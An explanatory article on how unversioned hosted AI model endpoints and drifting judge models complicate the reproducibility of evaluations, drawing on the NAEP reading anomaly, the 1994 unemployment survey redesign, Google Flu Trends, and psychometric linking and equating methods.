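# Unversioned AI model endpoints and the reproducibility of evaluations

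## What is an unversioned model endpoint?

An unversioned model endpoint is an internet address and model name through which people use an AI model that runs on a company's computers. The name does not commit the company to one version of the model, so the company can replace or adjust the system behind it without breaking programs that use the name. This is convenient for most customers but a problem for anyone who takes measurements through the endpoint, because two runs of the same test under the same name, a month apart, may have tested different systems.

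Much of what researchers, regulators and the public know about AI models comes from evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many evaluations have to go through a company's endpoint because most companies with leading models do not release them for others to run. Educational testers and survey researchers faced a related problem decades earlier, when exams and questionnaires changed between measurements, and they developed ways to detect the change, estimate its size and correct for it. How far their methods help with hosted models depends on what can change in a hosted model, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

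### From request to answer

A program that uses a hosted model sends a request containing a model name, some text and a few settings. The available settings differ by model. Users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can choose the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must leave out the settings for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and for log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Some other endpoints do return log probabilities.

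The provider's system then looks up the name. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed name, which often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a different version over time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, contrasts the alias `gpt-4o` with the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Using the snapshot's name instead of the alias is called version pinning. The catalogue lists a missing pin as a fault because the program's behaviour can change even when its source code does not.

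Some aliases are designed to switch to newer models. Google changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release of that type of model and gives two weeks' notice by email. Even for its "stable" names, Google says only that they "usually don't change". OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` on October 7 and again on November 24, according to its *Changelog* (2026). An alias can also point different customers to different models on the same day. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide to its safeguards and restricted-access programmes for security work, warns that the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

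A model's name is a poor guide to whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes two conventions for Claude models. Under the older one, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Names since the 4.6 generation have no date, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself the snapshot. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra` under "snapshots and aliases". Two names can also lead to the same system. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports 1,800 trials run through the aliases `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`. Every successful trial returned the same model identifier and system fingerprint, a code that some providers include to identify the configuration that produced a response.

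Once the name has led to a version, a router picks a machine to run it. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and InfoQ (2025) reported the company's account of how a routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug had each degraded answers on some of them. The provider may also place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code. It withdrew the instruction after four days, having found that it hurt the quality of the code in combination with other prompt changes.

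Filters come next, or run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how they work on recent Claude models. A safety classifier can decline a request before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. The user's program then receives an ordinary response rather than an error, with a label marking the refusal and possibly no text. A scoring script that ignores the label would count this as a wrong answer. If the user has turned on fallback, Anthropic passes the declined request to another Claude model, and for about an hour it can send later requests in the same conversation directly to that model. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but an evaluator who does not check it may combine results from two models into one score.

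The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they are the main influence on what it can do. Inference software uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This software has its own versions and bugs. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an error in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The model names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

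The serving stack is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer: system prompts, filters, routing, inference software and hardware. Under an alias, the weights and the serving stack can both change. Under a snapshot name, the provider promises to keep the weights, but usually little else. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which selects the next token) can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, observe that providers update such layers on their own schedules, often without changing the public name. They define referential stability as a name leading to the same configuration over a stated period and set of users, which is what an evaluator would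 want. A silent change is one that users are not told about, unlike OpenAI's image repair, which the company announced.

### Two roles for a hosted model

In its more familiar role, a hosted model is what a benchmark measures, using a set of questions and a scoring rule. For example, a team might test how well a hosted model translates 300 documents, then repeat the test later with the same documents. During the machine translation study *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), an alias changed and the average output shrank from 244 characters to 34, although the code and prompts stayed the same.

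A hosted model can also be the measuring instrument. Researchers use models to label survey answers, rate comments for toxicity and, very often, grade the output of other models. A model used for grading in this way is called a judge model. Suppose a company keeps 500 replies from its customer service chatbot and has a judge model grade them in March and again in September. The replies are the same both times, so if the average grade moves by more than chance allows, the grading has changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat this as a question of whether the score still means what its users think.

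A single study often uses one hosted model to answer the questions and another to grade the answers. The score then depends on two endpoints, and either provider can alter it by changing its model.

### Reliability, validity, drift and reproducibility

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of an unchanged object agree. Validity is how well a score reflects what its users take it to reflect. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy gives reliable but wrong readings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, similarly found that averaging several gradings of an essay made the score steadier but no closer to human graders' scores.

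Instrument drift is change over time in how an instrument scores the same object. A judge model can drift in a single step when its provider points the alias at a new version. Even a highly reliable judge can drift. Its scores may be almost perfectly consistent within March and within September but harsher in September, and repeating calls on the same day would not reveal the change.

Reproducibility usually means that other people who follow the same procedure get the same result, apart from chance. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) follows the US National Academies in dividing this into two kinds. Computational reproducibility means recovering the published figures from the archived data and specifications. Replication means running the study again on new data. If the researchers saved the model's outputs, computational reproducibility doesn't depend on the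 provider. Replication does, because it needs the endpoint. Joshi writes that "an identifier addresses a service, not an artefact", so the model behind the same identifier can change.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a failed replication through a hosted model has three possible explanations: the original claim was wrong, the two teams' methods differed, or the system changed while its name stayed the same. The person repeating the study cannot tell which. Researchers who run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines can rule out a changed system, because a known version stays the same. For closed models, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends reporting at least the approximate version and the date of the run. This tells later readers when they should not assume the same behaviour, but it does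 not restore their access to the old system.

### A sum with three terms

The difficulty fits in one line:

*observed change in score = change in the system + change in the instrument + sampling noise*

Sampling noise is the part due to chance in which questions were in the test and which of several possible answers the model gave. It is the only one of the three terms that an evaluator can estimate from the scores alone.

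Take a model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly in March and 74% in September. If the two runs are independent, each with its own random draw of questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance) is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = √0.00176 ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. The fall of 6 points is 1.4 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 2, so the data are compatible with no change at all.

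More data can settle whether the fall is due to chance. With 2,000 questions in each run and the same two percentages, the standard error drops to 1.3 points, so the fall is 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Asking the same 200 questions both times also helps, because both runs then include the same hard questions. If the model now gets 20 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong, the net loss is still 12 questions, or 6 points, but the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the fall is 2.3 standard errors.

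Suppose the fall from 80% to 74% is real and a hosted judge model did the marking. The provider of the tested model may have pointed the alias at a weaker version while the judge stayed the same. The tested model may instead be unchanged, with the judge now rejecting answers it used to accept. Or the tested model may have improved by 3 points while a stricter judge took away 9. Running another ten thousand questions would only measure the 6-point fall more precisely. A benchmark with a fixed answer key is less exposed, but its instrument term can still be nonzero, because somebody may have updated the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text or reworded the instructions that go with each question.

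A little notation shows what is missing. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a version of a judge model as a function that turns an object into a score, and the description suits any instrument. Let m₁ and m₂ be the instrument on the first and second occasion, and x₁ and x₂ the system. Leaving noise aside, the observed change is m₂(x₂) − m₁(x₁). Adding and subtracting m₂(x₁) gives

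m₂(x₂) − m₁(x₁) = [m₂(x₂) − m₂(x₁)] + [m₂(x₁) − m₁(x₁)].

The first bracket is the change in the system and the second is the change in the instrument. Both contain m₂(x₁), the score the new instrument would give the old system. An ordinary repeat of an evaluation never produces this score. To get it, the evaluator needs the old system still running or, if the instrument is a judge, the old system's saved answers.

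The sum is also a simplification, because the change can be split another way, using m₁(x₂), the old instrument's score for the new system. The two splits agree only if the instrument's shift is the same for both systems. If a judge becomes harsher only towards long answers, and the new system writes longer answers than the old one, the judge's shift will lower the new system's score more. The size of "the change in the instrument" then depends on which system's answers are used to calculate it.

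Joshi shows how large the instrument term can be. The study used a chess variant in which a player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for probabilities of where the opponent's royal piece was. The score is the average squared error of the model's probabilities minus the error from treating all the opponent's pieces as equally likely, so a positive score is worse than an even guess. On fresh games with the original set-up, the model scored +0.0530. Joshi then ran the original set-up and a rebuilt one back to back on a single day, under the same model name. The rebuilt one scored 0.0429 lower (95% interval 0.0182 to 0.0667), a shift nearly as large as the deficit the study had set out to check. Six parts of the set-up changed together, including some of the model's own settings, so we can't tell from the comparison which part mattered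 or assign the whole shift to the instrument. A change in the system between the two runs is also unlikely, but not ruled out, since they used the same model name on the same day. The estimated effect of time was −0.0166, with an interval from −0.0483 to +0.0157, which is too wide to show whether the service had changed.

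## How have changed instruments misled tests and surveys?

In 1963 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley published *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a short guide to what can go wrong when researchers compare measurements taken before and after an event. One of the eight rival explanations they listed for a difference is "instrumentation", a change between measurements in the instrument or the people using it. A spring scale may stretch with use, and essay graders may become stricter. For essays, they suggested shuffling the early and late ones together and having graders mark them without knowing which came first.

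Stored essays can be scored again, but the 17-year-olds of 1984 could not come back to take the 1986 test, and nobody can go back to measure last year's labour market or last winter's flu. A reading test, an unemployment survey and a flu tracker all ran into this problem, and the people running them had very different chances of correcting it.

### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. It reports averages for the country and for large groups, not scores for individuals. Between 1984 and 1986, the average reading score of the 17-year-olds appeared to fall by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The 9-year-olds' average fell too, though by less, and the 13-year-olds' rose slightly.

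Officials did not believe the drop was real. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, argued that a real drop of that size would have been obvious to everyone. Scores for 13-year-olds and scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither the publishers of other tests nor state testing officials had seen a similar decline. NAEP delayed its report on reading trends while it looked for a cause. One suggested cause was that some pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

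There were plenty of more ordinary possible causes, none of which looks like a change in what the test measured. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, had redesigned it, and *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had set out the changes beforehand. They included a new definition of which pupils counted as each age, and a single testing period in the spring instead of three spread over the school year. The 1984 assessment had covered reading and writing, while the 1986 one combined reading with mathematics, science and computer competence, so the reading questions came in a different order and alongside different questions. Pupils also had to answer more questions about their backgrounds, and they took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984.

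Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not rule out the design changes. They concluded that the size of the changes' effect could not be measured from existing data. Pupils took one version of the test in 1984 and another in 1986, so comparing the two years' scores could not separate the effect of the design changes from a real change in reading ability.

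The Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, to investigate separately. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported the panel's findings. Most members thought the earlier date and the extra background questions had probably hurt the weaker pupils most, since the gap between high and low scorers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high. Tougher graduation rules introduced in 1983 may have led more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds still in school. Repairing the test could not correct for such a change in who took it.

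Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and came from changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics (teaching children to sound out words). She thought this could have especially harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large one.

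The dispute needed new data, and NAEP collected them in 1988 by giving the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to pupils in the same year. This is called a bridge study. In the notation used earlier for instruments and the things they measure, write m₈₄ and m₈₆ for the two versions and x₈₄, x₈₆ and x₈₈ for the pupils of each year. If comparable groups of 1988 pupils take the two versions, any gap between their averages beyond chance comes from the versions. Subtracting this gap from the original result gives

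estimated change in pupils, 1984 to 1986 = [m₈₆(x₈₆) − m₈₄(x₈₄)] − [m₈₆(x₈₈) − m₈₄(x₈₈)].

As an invented example, suppose that scores appeared to fall by 10 points from 1984 to 1986, and that pupils in 1988 scored 8 points lower on the 1986 version of the test than on the 1984 version. The estimated real fall would then be 2 points, assuming that the change of version affected pupils in 1986 and 1988 equally.

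*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the analysis. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 pupils were back at their 1984 level. The steep drops in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. So the changed test accounted for most of the apparent fall, but not all of it, and *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) blamed order and context only "in part". The correction also turned the 13-year-olds' slight gain into a slight loss. If that change is more than noise, the new test made 13-year-olds look better and the other two age groups look worse, and a single correction for all three would have been wrong.

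Chall was partly right, since some decline remained after the correction. But it was small and had disappeared two years later, so a lasting change in how schools taught reading is an unlikely explanation. NAEP's officials described the results as "not fully understood" and left 1986 out of the published trend. Education Week (1990) reported that in this trend, 17-year-olds improved between 1984 and 1988 and 9-year-olds stayed level. Including the 1986 figures would have made it look as if American teenagers' reading had fallen sharply and then recovered.

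Zwick and her colleagues drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two assessments in a row. NAEP went further and created two assessments. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a main assessment that can follow changes in teaching and a long-term trend assessment that keeps the same booklets and procedures. The trend assessment is still in use. In June 2026, Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* used its results to report that 13-year-olds were reading about as well as those of 50 years earlier.

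Keeping the measure fixed does not fully solve the problem, though. Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. The question got easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Questions can also go out of date. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reviews the objectives for NAEP's first mathematics assessment, which included 17-year-olds being able to calculate with a slide rule. When NAEP had to update the trend assessment's procedures in 2004, it ran the old and new ones side by side, in what is called an overlap period, and the results were only a few points apart.

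### The unemployment rate in 1994

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, for which interviewers question about 60,000 households a month. By the early 1990s the survey's wording had hardly changed since 1967, but society had, and as with the acid rain question, the same words now measured something different. Under the manual, interviewers were to choose their opening question by looking at the person. They asked anyone who appeared to be a homemaker about keeping house, and most other adults about working. People had also come to use "layoff" to mean losing a job for good, when it used to mean a temporary break before the employer called them back.

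The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau wrote a new questionnaire, put it on laptops and planned to switch in January 1994. Some of the changes had been waiting since the 1980s because there was no money for an overlap sample large enough to measure how they would affect the figures. This time the Bureau of Labor Statistics paid for one, and from July 1992 to December 1993 interviewers used the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households while the main survey continued with the old one.

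In 1993 the unemployment rate in the parallel survey was 0.45 percentage points higher than in the main survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then adjusted for known differences between the old, parallel and new surveys, including new population weights, which alone made a difference of 0.10 points, and the share of interviews done from telephone centres. Its best estimate was that the whole redesign raised the measured rate by 0.56 points. The published rate was a little under 7%, so this would have been a substantial jump without any change in the economy.

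The Bureau had another check from January to May 1994, after the main survey switched to the new method and the parallel survey switched to the old one. If the new method raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey should now have given the lower rate. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, found that it still gave the higher one.

A little algebra shows why the swap matters. Let n be the effect of the new method, and s the effect of everything else that was peculiar to the parallel survey. Then, apart from sampling error,

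parallel minus main, before January 1994 = s + n
parallel minus main, after January 1994 = s − n.

The first phase gives only the sum of n and s, and the Bureau had in effect assumed that s was zero once it had adjusted for the known differences. With both phases, n is half the difference between the two gaps and s is half their sum. Polivka and Miller estimated n at 0.079 and s at 0.41, which correspond to gaps of about 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 after it. If the new method had caused the whole first gap, the second would have been −0.49.

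The standard error of n was 0.076, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.23. The data are compatible with no effect on the overall rate, but hardly compatible with 0.45.

This result also assumes that each method worked the same way before and after the swap, which the swap cannot prove. The two gaps would also fit the assumption that the parallel survey had no peculiarities, but that would mean the new method raised the unemployment rate by 0.49 points in 1993 and lowered it by 0.33 points in 1994. Polivka and Miller's reading is much more plausible. It agrees with a separate estimate, based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, which put the combined effect of the new methods and population weights at about 0.08 points.

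Households' memory of the other questionnaire probably does not explain the gap between the surveys. In January 1994, 88% of the parallel survey's respondents had already answered the new version. By May the share had fallen to 50% as new households replaced old ones, yet the gap did not shrink or change sign.

The reasons the parallel survey was unusual are less certain. In focus groups, supervisors said that its interviewers had smaller caseloads, which gave them more time to pursue households that had not responded, and that its supervisors had more time to deal with problems in the field. The two samples were also drawn differently, and people may behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment. The Bureau had adjusted for the differences it could quantify, which did not include the lighter workload.

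It would be wrong to conclude that the redesign changed nothing. The overall unemployment rate came through almost untouched, but many of the figures beneath it did not. Polivka and Miller's factors for converting old figures to the new basis include these:

| Figure | Effect of the new method |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over | up 69% |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 15 weeks or more | up 17% |
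| Share of workers who are part-time | up 10% |
| Share of workers who are part-time for economic reasons | down 19% |
| Discouraged workers, as a share of people outside the labour force | down 50% |

Some of these shifts were intended. "Discouraged workers" are people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none to find. The new survey counted them only if they had looked for work within the past year and were available to start, which cut their number in half. An economist who compared the unadjusted figures for 1993 and 1994 would have seen what looked like a large fall in discouragement, and would not have found the problem by checking the headline rate.

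### Google Flu Trends

NAEP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics controlled their own instruments, but Google Flu Trends took its data from a search engine that other people at Google were constantly changing for other reasons. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculates this share from doctors' reports, but its figures arrive a week or two late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures, picked 45 that together followed them closely, and fitted a formula that turned the frequency of those searches into an estimate of current illness.

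In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends' search-based estimate of flu was more than double the CDC's. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, whether high or low) of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple forecast based on the time of year and the CDC's figures from a couple of weeks earlier. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

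Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to the search engine were a likely cause of the long run of overestimates. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu in general might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu, and a formula fitted to older behaviour would count the extra searches as illness. Google made many other changes too, and its search blog listed 86 in June and July 2012 alone.

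But the model also had weaknesses unrelated to changes in the service. The engineers had chosen from 50 million search terms to fit 1,152 data points, and with that many to choose from, some will match by luck. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, which track the flu only because both have their season in winter. The original version badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, two years before Google started suggesting extra searches. An overestimate one week also tended to be followed by another the next, so regular comparison with the CDC's figures would have let the engineers correct much of the error, whatever its cause.

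Press coverage is a third possible cause, since alarming news makes healthy people search for symptoms. It may well have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it is a poor explanation for errors that lasted two years.

The timing suggests that changes to the search engine pushed the estimates too high in 2011 and kept them there, but the 2009 failure and the basketball searches show that the formula was fragile anyway. Nobody has been able to measure how much each cause contributed, because that would require running the 2010 and 2012 search engines side by side for the same public in the same flu season. Outsiders could not make even a rough estimate, since Google never published the 45 search terms. The company stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

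### Who changed the instrument, and who could bring the old one back

In the two government cases, the people who changed the instrument were also responsible for the trend data, so they had a reason to investigate and the authority to do it. The engineers who changed Google's search engine were trying to improve search, and the flu estimates were a by-product. A researcher who uses a hosted model is in much the same position as a reader of those estimates.

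Announcing a change helped less than one might expect. The Educational Testing Service described its new design a year in advance, but the results still baffled its staff. Google announced its new search features, but nobody connected them with flu estimates at the time. In both cases the change was public, but people had no measurement of its effect on the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics both announced its change and measured the effect, but its first measurement was wrong.

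Being able to run the old version helped most in working out what a change had done. NAEP reprinted its 1984 booklets in 1988 and got a rough answer two years after the damage. The Bureau sent interviewers out again with the paper questionnaire and got a fairly precise answer after five months of swapped methods. Google Flu Trends had no old version to go back to. The CDC's figures could show how wrong its estimates were, but not which change had caused the error.

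## How are scores kept comparable when an instrument changes?

Psychologists, test companies and statistical agencies share a set of methods for comparing scores when an instrument changes. Each method keeps something else the same, either some of the questions, the kind of people who answer (as in NAEP's 1988 bridge study), or a stock of answers written earlier. Each relies on assumptions about the part that stays the same, and researchers can check only some of them against the data.

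### When averages are comparable

Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same true level get the same expected score on every occasion, or in every group. Researchers usually state it through a model of how a person answers one question:

*score = intercept + loading × true level + error*

Suppose people rate their loneliness in a survey on a scale from 0 to 10. The true level is the loneliness the survey is meant to measure. The loading is how much the answer rises when the true level rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer of someone whose true level is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer and is assumed to average out to zero.

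Write τ for the intercept, λ for the loading and μ for the average true level. Between two occasions, the average answer changes by

(τ₂ − τ₁) + λ₂μ₂ − λ₁μ₁.

If the intercept and loading stay the same, this reduces to λ(μ₂ − μ₁), which is zero when loneliness has not changed. Otherwise the average answer can change even when loneliness has not. With an intercept of 2, a loading of 0.8 and an average true level of 5, the average answer is 6. If a new wording makes people more reluctant to admit to loneliness and lowers the intercept to 1, the average answer falls to 5 although nobody is less lonely. A fall in the loading from 0.8 to 0.6 instead would have the same effect.

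Researchers who ask several questions about the same thing test for invariance in three steps, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out for the European Social Survey. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same thing on each occasion. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships, such as how steeply loneliness rises with age, because adding a constant to everyone's answer doesn't change the slope. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. If even configural invariance fails, comparing scores makes no sense, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire.

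A researcher runs the test by fitting the model twice, once letting the loadings or intercepts differ between occasions and once forcing them to be equal. If the model with equal values fits the answers clearly worse, at least one question has changed. But the test can only detect a question that has changed relative to the others. If a new introduction to the survey lowered the answers to every question in proportion to that question's loading, the model with equal values would fit just as well, and the drop would appear as a lower average true level.

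### Why something has to stay fixed

Item response theory, the standard mathematics of large tests, makes the same problem easy to see. For a question marked right or wrong, a common version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a = 1 and the difficulty then rises by 0.5, the chance drops to 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

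Testers call a change over time in a question's a or b item parameter drift. NAEP's acid rain question drifted when the subject got into the news and b fell. When a single question drifts, it stands out from the rest. But suppose every question becomes 0.5 harder. Since

θ − (b + 0.5) = (θ − 0.5) − b,

the probability of every answer is exactly what it would be if the questions had stayed the same and everyone's ability had fallen by 0.5. Testing a million more pupils would not help, because the two explanations predict the same data.

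The software still has to choose a zero point for the scale, usually by setting average ability to zero. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that the average is then zero by construction, whatever the population is like. If a tester analyses two years separately in this way, a real fall in ability will appear instead as a rise in the difficulty of every question. To recover the fall, the tester has to declare that certain questions, called the anchor set, have not changed.

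The choice of anchors can decide which questions seem to have changed. In one example, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) analyzes the same answers twice with different anchors. A question that seems to have shifted in the first analysis is the anchor in the second, where it looks unchanged because the analysis assumes it is. Three questions that looked unchanged in the first analysis then seem to have shifted in the opposite direction.

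This also happens with real exams. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Using the tenth question instead shifted all the estimated differences by the same amount. A statistical rule for choosing the anchor from the data selected the twelfth question.

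### Finding anchors that have drifted

Testers usually use many anchor questions and look for any that have moved differently from the rest. Suppose ten anchor questions appear in two years' tests, and the tester sets average ability to zero in each year. Nine of them seem to have become 0.30 harder and the tenth 0.90 harder. The average shift is 0.36, so pupils' ability at first seems to have fallen by 0.36.

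The next step is to measure how far each anchor is from that average. The nine are 0.06 below it and the tenth is 0.54 above it, so the root mean square distance is

√((9 × 0.06² + 0.54²) / 10) = 0.18.

One rule of thumb is to drop any anchor more than twice this distance from the average. The tenth is three times this distance from it, so the tester drops it and recalculates the shift from the other nine. The estimated fall in ability is now 0.30.

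The rule assumes that most of the questions have not changed. If the nine questions had drifted together and the tenth had stayed the same, the rule would have thrown out the only good anchor. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that results can mislead if even one anchor has changed, and notes that several automatic methods for picking anchors assume that many of the questions are unchanged. In NAEP's 1986 reading test, the new context probably made many of the old questions harder at once, which a search for outliers cannot detect.

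An anchor that has not drifted can still be unhelpful if the tester has too little data to know its difficulty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), which deals with a set of test questions that a company keeps adding to, removes an anchor if separate estimation runs have not settled on the same values for it. It also gives more weight to anchors that more people have answered, and includes the uncertainty of the link between periods in the final estimates. Omitting that uncertainty would make a comparison between two years look more precise than it is.

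### Converting scores from one form to another

Equating converts scores from one version of an instrument to the scale of another. An exam board needs it whenever it writes a new form of its exam, because no two sets of questions are equally hard. The simplest method treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations above or below the average of the same group:

old-scale score = M_old + (S_old / S_new) × (new score − M_new)

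Here M and S are the mean and standard deviation of an anchor group's scores on each form. Suppose that a group takes both forms, and that its scores have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10 on the old form, and 70 and 8 on the new one. A new score of 78 becomes

62 + (10/8) × (78 − 70) = 72.

Scores on the new form are closer together, so being 8 points above average is a stronger result than it was on the old form. Subtracting only the 8-point gap between the averages would have ignored this and given an incorrect score of 70.

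Few candidates want to take an exam twice. An exam board can instead give the two forms to randomly chosen halves of a large group, which should be equally able apart from chance. If different people take the exam each year, it can put some of the same questions in both forms and use them to find out how the groups differ. Suppose the figures in the example came from two separate groups, and both forms included the same 20 questions:

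| Group | Whole form | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Took the old form | mean 62, SD 10 | mean 10, SD 4 |
| Took the new form | mean 70, SD 8 | mean 12, SD 4 |

A score of 78 on the new form is one standard deviation above the average for the group that took it, which corresponds to 16 on the shared questions. In the group that took the old form, 16 on those questions is one and a half standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 77 on the whole form. The earlier answer of 72, calculated as if the two groups were equally able, would have been 5 points too low because the group that took the new form was better at the shared questions.

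This calculation assumes that the relationship between the shared questions and the rest of the form is the same in both groups. More generally, a good conversion should not depend on whose scores the board used to calculate it. Kim and Kolen tested this in 2010 by comparing repeat and first-time candidates for the American Medical College Admission Test. According to the summary in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), they found some evidence that repeaters affected the conversion, and the size of the effect varied by gender.

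A straight-line conversion is not enough when the two forms spread people out differently at different parts of the scale. A new form with many easy questions and few hard ones will separate weak candidates well but crowd strong ones together near the top, which a straight-line conversion cannot correct. In the example where one group took both forms, the conversion would also turn a score of 0 on the new form into −25.5 on the old one.

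Equipercentile equating allows for a curved relationship between scores on the old and new forms. It matches scores that have the same percentage of the group below them. If 90% score below 81 on the new form and 90% score below 76 on the old one, an 81 on the new form is converted to a 76 on the old. This takes a lot of data, especially for very high and very low scores, which few people get. With item response theory, a tester can instead find the ability at which the expected score on the new form is 81, then calculate the expected score on the old form at that ability. This needs less data at the extremes but depends on the item response model being right.

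A curve can't make scores comparable if the test forms measure different things. The same arithmetic could convert people's heights into weights with the correct average and spread, but the converted figure would be a poor guide to what any particular person weighs.

### Graders who become stricter

Scores on essay exams also depend on the people who mark them. A grader's severity, a systematic tendency to give lower scores than a reference does, can change from one year to the next. Trend scoring checks for this by mixing old scripts into new marking sessions, much as Campbell and Stanley recommended for early and late essays. The graders mark the old scripts without seeing the earlier scores.

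Suppose last year's essays averaged 3.4 points and this year's average 3.2. This year's graders also mark a representative sample of last year's essays, which had averaged 3.4 the first time, and give them 3.1. In the notation used earlier, this supplies the missing quantity m₂(x₁), the new instrument's score for the old work:

change in pupils = 3.2 − 3.1 = +0.1
change in graders = 3.1 − 3.4 = −0.3

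With this adjustment, the apparent fall of 0.2 becomes a small rise. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes such adjustments as conceptually simple, but they depend on the sample of old scripts being representative. Testers often choose an unrepresentative sample, for instance by taking equal numbers of scripts with each score so that there are enough very good and very bad ones.

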